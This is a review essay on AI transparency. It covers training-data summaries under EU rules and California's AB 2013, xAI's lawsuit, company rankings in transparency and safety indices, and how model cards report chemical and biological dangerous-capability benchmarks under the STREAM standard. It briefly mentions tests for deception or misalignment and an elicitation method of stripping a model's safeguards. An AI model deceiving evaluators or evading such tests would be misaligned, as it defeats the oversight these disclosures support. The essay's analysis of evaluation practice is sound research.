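The grades are a rough guide to how well providers filled in the form. Blankvoort and a colleague shared the work on the first five documents, one scoring and the other checking, so these documents did not get two independent scores. The researchers also chose the weights themselves. Readers can learn little about hazards from the grades, because only 17 of the 242 items concern data processing, and those are split between copyright opt-outs and illegal content. A company can also get a high grade because it has little to disclose, as Bria AI did after training its image generator only on licensed pictures.

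According to the AI Accountability Lab, no provider had listed the websites it crawled as of August, although the form explicitly requires this. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its many editions they used, so nobody could check an edition for abusive or poisoned pages. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for the model in question.

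xAI's summary for Grok contained nothing about removing child sexual abuse material. That omission stands out because a proposed class action, which Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes, alleges that xAI reuses abusive images made by Grok as training data. No court has ruled on the allegation. A specific statement in the summary could have given both sides something to test.

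### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the law's 12 topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

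Personal information is the only one of the four hazards on that list. However, developers must disclose whether and why they cleaned or processed the data. This seems to include biosecurity filtering, so on paper the California law covers hazardous knowledge more than the much longer European form does. But a developer could meet the requirement with a phrase such as "we filter data for safety".

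*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the data disclosures that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had posted by about the time the law took effect. OpenAI's short document named broad categories such as publicly available data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to Gemini, and acknowledged that some datasets include personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

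xAI sued on December 29, 2025, before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", in words that Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted from the complaint. Its case is that California is taking its property by making it reveal trade secrets, and is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California's answer is that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product, which a state may require a seller to give, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

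On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, Popular AI reported. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the case, so a ruling would not settle whether the law is constitutional. The law remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary with broad categories much like OpenAI's.

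MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief supporting AB 2013 from AI researchers and two advocacy groups, who told the court that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information and illegal material. A high-level summary of the data can also conceal such material. LAION disclosed far more than AB 2013 requires, and the illegal images still went unnoticed for more than a year and a half.

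### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws tend to fail in three ways. One is what they call the specification gap, in which the required disclosure is too weak for its stated purpose. They demonstrate it by matching each purpose with the least disclosure that would achieve it. The laws mostly require descriptions, and a general description is enough to find out whether a model's training data included any personal information. But someone who wants to know whether the data included their own photograph needs membership access, which lets them submit an item and learn whether it was in the data. An auditor checking whether a dataset is representative needs a large sample or the whole dataset.

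The enforcement gap is that no one makes companies publish or checks that what they publish is accurate. The paper's main example is food labelling, which inspired many proposals for AI documentation. In 1994, US regulators tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. They later stopped random testing. California's AB 2013 does not name an enforcement agency, and the state's general unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Full disclosure could expose a company to copyright suits that would cost it far more.

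The impact gap is that even an accurate disclosure may change nothing. Consumers may not understand it or may have no better product to switch to. Companies may also comply in unhelpful ways. For example, after the US required food labels to declare sesame, more foods began to list it as an ingredient.

The evidence on the specification gap strongly supports Shen and colleagues, and hazards are a better example than most of their own. Finding the illegal images in LAION-5B required the whole dataset, not just a description of it. But their argument understates the value of data disclosure in one respect. They point out that a developer can correct for biased data later in training, so a flawed dataset need not produce a flawed model. This seems less true of dangerous knowledge, at least in open-weight models. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, removing text containing such knowledge before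 training gave more lasting protection than adding safeguards afterwards, so knowing what a developer filtered would help readers judge the risk.

The record on enforcement is more mixed. The threat of action seems to have produced documents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published in California around the time the state could first sue them, and the number of European summaries grew quickly around the date when fines became possible. Some of that growth came from new models, though, and a few large companies had published earlier. The size of the penalty may matter less than Shen and colleagues suggest, since three of the largest developers published promptly when they faced possible fines of $2,500. By August, no provider had listed the domains it had crawled, despite possible European fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No one is known to have checked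 any of the summaries against the training data. The European Commission plans to check that providers have filled in the form correctly, but not whether they trained on any particular work.

There is very little evidence on whether the laws have had an impact. Shen and colleagues recommend that laws equip intermediaries, such as journalists and researchers, to interpret disclosures for everyone else, and the AI Accountability Lab has begun to do this. The Apertus team met the lab's researchers, accepted the problems they had found and promised to address them in its next summary. The summary for Apertus 1.5 then received a B+ for transparency, slightly below the original's A. No study has yet shown that either law led a developer to remove hazardous data or decide against collecting it.

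## Expert scoring of companies against lists of indicators

Automated counts provide little information about the companies that build the most capable models, so researchers usually compare those companies by hand, using a list of indicators, each a specific practice or piece of information. Two prominent indices rank companies this way, and a third study scores developers' release reports on seven topics. Their results differ on which companies do best, mainly because their lists cover different things.

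### How an index works

The best documented scoring exercise is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford has published three times since October 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the year-long process of producing the third edition.

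The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index defines 100 indicators: 34 concern data, computing power and other resources, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern what happens after release. Each indicator has notes on what earns the point and an example of a sufficient answer. The wording of an indicator affects how much detail a company must disclose. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically worked on in the later stages of training.

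The team then asked 23 companies to report on every indicator for their flagship models. Seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team compiled the reports from public documents. The remaining ten dropped out of the index, including one that explained it did not see itself as an AI developer.

Two researchers scored each company independently on each indicator, giving one point or none. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and could dispute them. Companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

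Companies can publish new information during this process, so the index creates some of the transparency it measures. This benefits readers, but scores then partly reflect how much work a company put into the index. If a company doesn't take part, its score depends on how well the researchers search. For the six companies without their own reports, the team also had an AI agent look for information. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. A zero may therefore mean that both searches missed something the company had published.

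### Scores for risks and safeguards

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller companies that sell models to businesses. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Only 11 of the 100 indicators directly concern the model's risks, the measures against them, or the risk levels at which the company would act.

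| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside organisations that tested the model before release | 2 |
| Outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| The safeguards it added in later training | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
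| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |

The four companies with risk test results were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue the company.

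The paper does not state the figure of two for outside testing before release, but its percentage scores imply that only IBM and Writer earned that point. This is surprising because Anthropic and OpenAI both named outside evaluators and earned the point for contracting them. Presumably they did not meet some detail of the indicator's specification. The "risk thresholds" in the last row are levels of risk at which a company would withhold a model or test it further, so they are broader than the rule-out threshold for a single test.

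Companies can earn the same point by disclosing very different amounts of information. IBM's answer on risk evaluation consisted of seven scores from ATTAQ, a measure of harmful responses, including 0.87 for deception and 0.86 for harmful information, where higher is better. The scores Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, although the flagship in the index was Granite 3.3. IBM is the only company whose risk tests an outsider could repeat, but its scores do not show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A 200-page system card with a chapter on that question would earn the same point.

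### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. About two-thirds of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from a change in which companies the team scored. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, however, lists the fall as its first finding, under the statement that companies "score worse this year".

The 2024 average covers 14 companies. The nine that returned in 2025 had averaged about 55 in 2024, so the departure of the others accounts for roughly 3 points of the decline. Those nine averaged 49 in 2025, so their own scores fell by about 6 points on average. The four newcomers lowered the overall average by another 8 points. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

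Changes in score also varied widely around the average 6-point drop. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. The other four companies lost fewer than 10 points each.

Some of the remaining 6 points must come from the new indicators. Only nine of the 100 are unchanged since 2024. The team wrote 55 from scratch and adapted 36, often making them stricter. A few became easier, since a company can now earn some points by saying that a supplier has the information and naming the supplier. Wan and colleagues do not report how the 2024 disclosures would score on the 2025 list, which would show the net effect of these changes.

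Participation also changed, as Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Reports compiled by the researchers score about half as much as those written by companies. Part of that gap probably reflects real secrecy, because companies without their own reports also scored lower on six indicators that depend on something public, such as a change log (3.5 points against 4.6). Mistral had also switched its flagship from an open-weight model to a closed one, so at least three changes contributed to its 37-point drop.

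The same caution applies to the rise in 2024, because that was the first year the team asked companies for reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each that year. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

Cases where a company stopped disclosing something specific are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the source of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs no longer gives the size of its training data or the energy used in training. Meta still names the type of chip it used but no longer says how many.

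These are clear losses, but few of them concern hazards. Two changes in policy disclosures come closest. Meta listed the categories of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4. In its GPT-4 card, OpenAI described how reviewers and software detect misuse, but it disclosed much less about this in its o3 card. Disclosure about protecting model weights from theft may have improved. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House better security had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some because they were asked to for the index.

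General transparency probably fell somewhat among the returning companies, with large differences between them. The index provides little evidence that disclosure about dangerous capabilities fell.

### Seven social impacts

A single point for risk evaluation cannot show which risks a developer tested or how well it described the tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined seven topics in more detail: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models since 2018 and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly from outsiders.

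Reuel and colleagues scored each source from 0 to 3 on a topic. A 0 means the source reports no evaluation, and a 1 means it makes only a vague mention, such as a warning that the model can be biased. A 2 means it gives a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 means it gives enough detail for a reader to understand what the result means. The scale therefore measures sufficiency as well as completeness, but not whether the evaluations were sound.

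Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third parties. (The quarterly figures for release reports alone average 0.56, so the 0.77 presumably includes material that developers published later.) The two averages are not directly comparable, because a release report gets a zero for every topic it leaves out. An outside study of bias is in the sample because it measures bias, and the 2.64 cannot include zeros for the other six topics, or it would be far lower. The third-party average therefore shows that outsiders who test a model usually explain what they did, but it doesn't measure how many models or topics they cover. They concentrate on popular models from the US and China.

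Outsiders cannot supply some of the information that developers leave out, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used or how much it paid its data workers. About 8% of release reports mentioned working conditions, and hardly any outside research covered the subject.

The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. These averages are unstable because some quarters have only a few models, so changes within one company are more informative. Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

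They also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One company interviewee said evaluations tend to happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. Another said companies avoid reporting environmental impacts because they do not want to look bad. Several interviewees said sensitive content received more attention, partly because a model that produces hate speech embarrasses its developer.

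Some gaps have a more innocent explanation. Interviewees said that several topics lack good methods and that smaller organisations lack the staff. But this cannot explain why developers stopped reporting emissions, since they had been able to report them before. The sample is small, with ten interviews mostly from Europe and North America, and the interviewees may not know why their employers made particular decisions. Still, their accounts fit the pattern in the scores.

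Reuel and colleagues left out dangerous-capability evaluations, including joint testing reports from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, because subjects like biosecurity were outside the study's scope. Over the same period, developers added long chapters on weapons and cyberattacks to their system cards. A developer could therefore score lower every year on social impacts while publishing more about catastrophic risks. Testing for catastrophic risks may even have displaced testing for social impacts, but nobody has studied whether it did.

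### What the grading sheets contain

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers many of the hazards that Reuel and colleagues left out. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition of the index, its fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected public documents up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the experts agreed.

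Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Mistral came last with 0.33. In the risk assessment domain, the top three each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

The sheets behind the grades are more useful for studying documentation than the grades themselves. They list what staff found for each company's flagship model, and the risk assessment sheets cover models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

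| Evidence about the flagship model | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Tests for biological or chemical weapons | 5 |
| Tests for cyberattacks | 5 |
| Tests for automating AI research | 4 |
| Tests for deception or misalignment | 5 |
| Tests for manipulating people | 3 |
| Some description of elicitation | 5 |
| Testing by outsiders before release | 4 |
| Controlled trials of whether the model helps people cause harm | 0 |
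| Independent review of the company's own evaluations | 0 |

Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. xAI provided less. It described one elicitation method, removing the model's safeguards, and reported nothing on automating AI research. The usual entry for the four companies not named here is "Not Mentioned". The presence of an entry in a sheet does not show how well the leading companies describe their biology tests.

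The two zeros have different meanings. Anthropic had run controlled trials with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had run one that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, so evidence from such trials exists but is out of date. The staff found no mention at any of the nine companies of an independent review, in which someone outside the company checks the company's own tests and its interpretation of them. Outside testing is more common, but it produces separate results without verifying the company's own.

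The institute also had to use some judgement in classifying the evidence. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The institute did not count this as risk assessment, because Z.ai presented the score as a measure of the model's skill. Anthropic used the same test as evidence for a conclusion about cyber risk. Readers can find such scores useful in either case.

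In the survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, and that it has the final say over what its system cards include from the testers' reports. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use. These details affect how far a reader should trust a card that mentions external testing.

### Grades for disclosure and grades for conduct

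Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5. This answer is excellent disclosure because it is specific and unambiguous, but the conduct it discloses is poor, and Z.ai failed the domain. The Transparency Index, by contrast, can give companies credit for a similar admission. In 2024, several companies improved their disclosures about data workers by clarifying that they had not used any.

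The Future of Life Institute's grades combine disclosure with other factors in varying proportions. Its "Current Harms" domain mostly covers outcomes, such as scores on safety benchmarks, lawsuits over suicides, and military use. "Information Sharing" is the closest to a grade for disclosure, and includes whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model). But its ten indicators also include whether the company supports safety regulation, endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, and answered the institute's own survey, so a company that published everything about its models could still lose marks for its policy positions.

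The risk assessment grade is meant to reflect companies' conduct, but the reviewers mostly had to infer that conduct from what the companies disclosed. Mistral received an F because the reviewers found no credible assessment. It may have tested its model without publishing the results, or it may not have tested it at all. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish secrecy from bad practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

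On the grading scale, an A in risk assessment requires both excellent evaluations and "no serious harm potential". A developer that carefully documented a dangerous model would therefore not earn an A, even though its documentation might be what the public needed.

### Why the rankings disagree

| Company | Wan and colleagues: overall (of 100) | Wan and colleagues: risk disclosure (of 5) | Future of Life Institute: risk assessment | Future of Life Institute: information sharing | Reuel and colleagues: social impacts (0–3) |
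|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | C+ | B+ | 0.51 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | C+ | B- | 1.30 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | C+ | B- | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | F | D- | 0.77 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | D+ | D+ | 1.18 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | F | D | – |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | F | D- | 0.32 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | D- | D | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | F | D | 0.29 |

(A dash marks a company that the index did not score or, in the last column, one that is missing from Reuel and colleagues' main chart.)

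IBM's first place is the easiest to misread. It finished 49 points ahead of Anthropic, but at least 31 of those points came from the 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources, where IBM had a perfect score and Anthropic got at most 3. On the ten indicators for risks and safeguards, IBM led by only 9 to 7. It told the index that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, which is tiny by the standards of the leading companies, so it probably has fewer secrets to protect. It also sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. (Wan and colleagues disclose that their Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which they say did not affect the scores.)

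The Future of Life Institute did not grade IBM, because it selects companies mainly by how capable their models are. Its index therefore doesn't contradict the other one, which shows that IBM is very open about Granite. Neither index shows how IBM's safety testing compares with Anthropic's.

The overall rankings of the eight companies that both indices cover are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean the same order). The main exception is DeepSeek, which came fourth of the eight in the Transparency Index, largely because of what it published about its model's design and training, and seventh in the other index, where the reviewers found almost nothing on safety. The indices also cover models about a year apart. Meta's D+ is for Muse Spark, which came with a long safety report, while its 31 points are for Llama 4.

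The social impact scores correlate only weakly (about 0.25) with the Future of Life Institute's ranking across the seven companies in both. Google and Meta lead on social impacts, and Anthropic comes fifth of the seven. Zeros for environmental costs and working conditions lower Anthropic's average, while a 2.75 for environmental costs raises Meta's. The averages also include earlier years, so Meta's detailed reports on early models still raise its score. The ranking has little bearing on pathogen risks. For bias, the separate bias scores are more informative than the averages, with Google at 2.0 and Anthropic at 1.22.

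Google's results conflict even on risk. It earned only one of the five points for risk disclosure in the Transparency Index, but reviewers a year later gave it a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. Timing may be one reason. The Index's indicator for risk evaluation requires a company to publish its results when it releases the model. The later reviewers graded a different Gemini model and also had a separate safety report to read.

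The two studies disagree most about xAI, which scored about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, where language models did the grading, and 14 in the Transparency Index. The greater weight the *Atlas* gives to safety cannot explain the gap, since xAI earned none of the Transparency Index's ten points for risks and safeguards. The two studies may have graded different versions of Grok. The *Atlas* also gives credit for just mentioning a topic, while Wan and colleagues give a point only when a disclosure meets a written standard.

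## How model reports describe their dangerous-capability tests

Judging how well a model report describes its dangerous-capability tests requires reading it closely against a more detailed checklist than the indices use. STREAM is one such checklist, for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. When three of its authors applied it to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025, they found good practice in each report but several gaps common to all of them.

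### What STREAM requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and the full point for also giving the further details required. The table shows one criterion from each group.

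| Group | Minimum | Full credit also requires | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | A sample question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the sample is typical of the test | Whether the test measures recall of facts or the ability to plan |
| Test construction and scoring | The answer format | Any departure from the designer's recommended method, with the reason | Whether the score is comparable with other scores on the same test |
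| Elicitation | The prompts, sampling method and tools | Much finer detail, including limits on time and tokens | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to test it |
| Model performance | A margin of error | How many times the developer ran the test | Whether a difference between two models is just noise |
| Baseline performance | Human scores, if people took the test | A margin of error for those scores, and any differences between the human and AI versions | Whether a score of 60% is alarming |
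| Interpretation of results | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance | Whether any result could have led to a different conclusion |

STREAM counts only what is in the model report itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores in their own paper and the developer didn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them. STREAM makes an exception for hazardous details, which a developer may withhold if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

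The standard also assesses only the reporting, so a developer could run a useless test, describe it fully and meet the standard in full. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, which seems too strict. For example, one criterion is how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. That is worth knowing, but a biologist could assess the tests without it.

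### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them independently checked each benchmark against each criterion and wrote down their reasons, though only one did this for the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three then reviewed every judgement together and resolved disagreements by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams, who could object before the results were final.

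This is a careful procedure, but all three coders had helped write STREAM. Other people might apply it differently, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge.

They counted 23 criteria rather than 28, presumably because some criteria are alternatives. A benchmark normally has either human graders or an automatic grader, and either has a human baseline or lacks one, so at most 23 can apply to any one benchmark. Of the 23, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met for at least one benchmark. No report even partly met the other seven.

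The 16 is a composite of the best practice in all three reports, and each report did considerably worse on any one benchmark.

| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (open-ended questions about laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench subset (biology research tasks), its best result | 11 of 23 |
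| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and weapons-knowledge test, its joint best result | 5 of 19 |

These figures give every criterion the same weight, so a developer gains as much by naming its automatic grader as by describing its elicitation. They also don't distinguish half points from full points. The gap between Gemini's report and the other two is large enough to remain despite both problems. Differences of one or two criteria probably mean little.

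Much of the missing information would have been easy to add. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could have copied some of it, such as the number of questions or human experts' scores, from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

### One virology test in two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, designed the test, and all three developers used some version of it. OpenAI had the model pick one correct answer, but SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer.

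When SecureBio tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on virology troubleshooting in the recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models scored 59% in the single-answer format, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. But 59% would be a rather low ceiling, and chance is another possible explanation. OpenAI gave no confidence intervals for this test, so readers could not tell how large a difference the two equal scores might hide. The two sets of results also came from slightly different question sets, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test.

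OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, but it could not have flagged the difference from SecureBio's recommended method, which SecureBio published only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI clearly reported a similar change to ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The virology score and the name of its format were accurate but still left readers with the wrong impression, so the example is better evidence of how much a test's format matters than of poor reporting by OpenAI.

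### Gemini's missing human baseline

Unlike the other two reports, Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones on every chemical and biological benchmark, but not whether any of the models was capable enough to cause concern.

Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six benchmarks, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The expert scores change the meaning of the chart considerably, because developers often treat a score below expert level as grounds for ruling out a danger.

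The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they answered the harder version and Gemini answered the easier one. So the expert scores that Reed and colleagues added for this test have the same kind of problem they identified in the o3 report, as they note in their caption.

Comparisons with earlier models have another weakness, which McCaslin and colleagues call a "ratcheting" effect. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, every report can describe a modest improvement even as successive models pass well beyond expert level.

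### What all three reports left out

Reed and colleagues name three of the seven criteria that no report met: example questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusions.

The lack of example questions matters most for private tests, because readers cannot look up the questions themselves. For Claude 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". That could describe either a quiz on published facts or a demanding exercise in planning an attack, and even one redacted question could have shown readers which it was. A high score would be much more worrying on the planning exercise.

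Developers may have withheld test questions for fear of helping attackers or contaminating the training data of future models, but neither concern is a strong reason to withhold a single redacted example. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to found. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) lists task examples among the details of biological tests that developers can generally publish, though it allows exceptions because the right level of disclosure for examples may depend on the results.

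The same document puts "in-depth evaluation methods" in a more restricted tier, to be shared only among trusted networks. This may help explain why the reports gave only basic information about elicitation. Prompts that bring out a model's knowledge of pathogens could help an attacker, and developers may also consider their methods commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues recommend showing the full details to an independent third party, who could publicly confirm that the developer had followed good practice. Without the details or such a confirmation, readers cannot check how well the elicitation was done.

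A falsification condition is a statement of what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for its tests but kept them mostly internal. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how it would combine the results. If a model passes the threshold on two benchmarks and falls short on three, for example, readers need to know whether that would have changed its risk level. Otherwise the developer could decide the risk level after seeing the scores.

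Developers reasonably object that the science is too immature for rigid rules and that they need to weigh the evidence as a whole. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance, which they could later depart from if they explained why. This seems a fair compromise because developers could still change their minds but would have to do so openly.

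### How far the comparison generalises

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or had published too little about their chemical and biological tests to allow a comparison. Typical reporting in spring 2025 was therefore probably worse than in these reports.

The comparison also covers only benchmarks, so it excludes red teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. Anthropic's Claude 4 report described a controlled trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. The trial is arguably more relevant than any multiple-choice test, but it did not affect the scores. STREAM has only preliminary guidance on reporting these trials, such as explaining how the researchers chose the task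 and disclosing the limits of harmless substitutes for real pathogens.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer reports

Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the comparison with newer reports. Excerpts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 cards, along with outside assessments, are enough to check several criteria for those two companies, but not to calculate a new score.

OpenAI seems to have moved to the harder virology format, since its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". Anthropic was still using the Virology Capabilities Test in June 2026 as one of its tests for the CB-1 level. Two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a note crediting an outside organisation, CAIS, with contributing to that evaluation. This small correction is useful because STREAM requires developers to disclose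 who worked on a test.

OpenAI has also described some of its newer private tests in more detail than Anthropic gave for its 33 questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several of these descriptions. One test, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model receives a hypothesis and some context, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Readers can tell from this what the test measures and why the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They can also see its main weakness, which is that 21 items are too few for a small difference between two models to mean much.

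The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts the biology tests into three groups: those used to assess the "High" capability level, those used to assess the "Critical" level, and those that are only informational. This grouping corresponds to a STREAM criterion on whether a test could provide strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. It also lets readers see that not every score is part of the case for release.

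The GPT-6.2 card is less informative about thresholds for at least one test. The test simulated several weeks of laboratory work, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms without guidance after the start. OpenAI acknowledged that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result, so for now no score on the test can rule anything out.

According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the version of Anthropic's safety framework adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. If so, readers can rely less on the thresholds for individual tests than they could in 2025, which makes it more important for Anthropic to state what would change its mind.

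The best example of useful detail in the newer cards is about elicitation. One test required Mythos 5.1 to design RNA sequences. Anthropic disclosed that it gave the model a GPU, one million tokens and two hours of tool use, while the human participants were to spend no more than two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used these figures to argue that the comparison with humans may have understated the model's ability. The post estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources and asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger token budget.

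Their estimate crudely compares thinking time by using researchers' wages and the price of tokens. But the request is sensible, and they could make it only because Anthropic had published the limits. None of the developers' 2025 reports described elicitation in enough detail to meet the criterion.

### Outside testers and expert judgement

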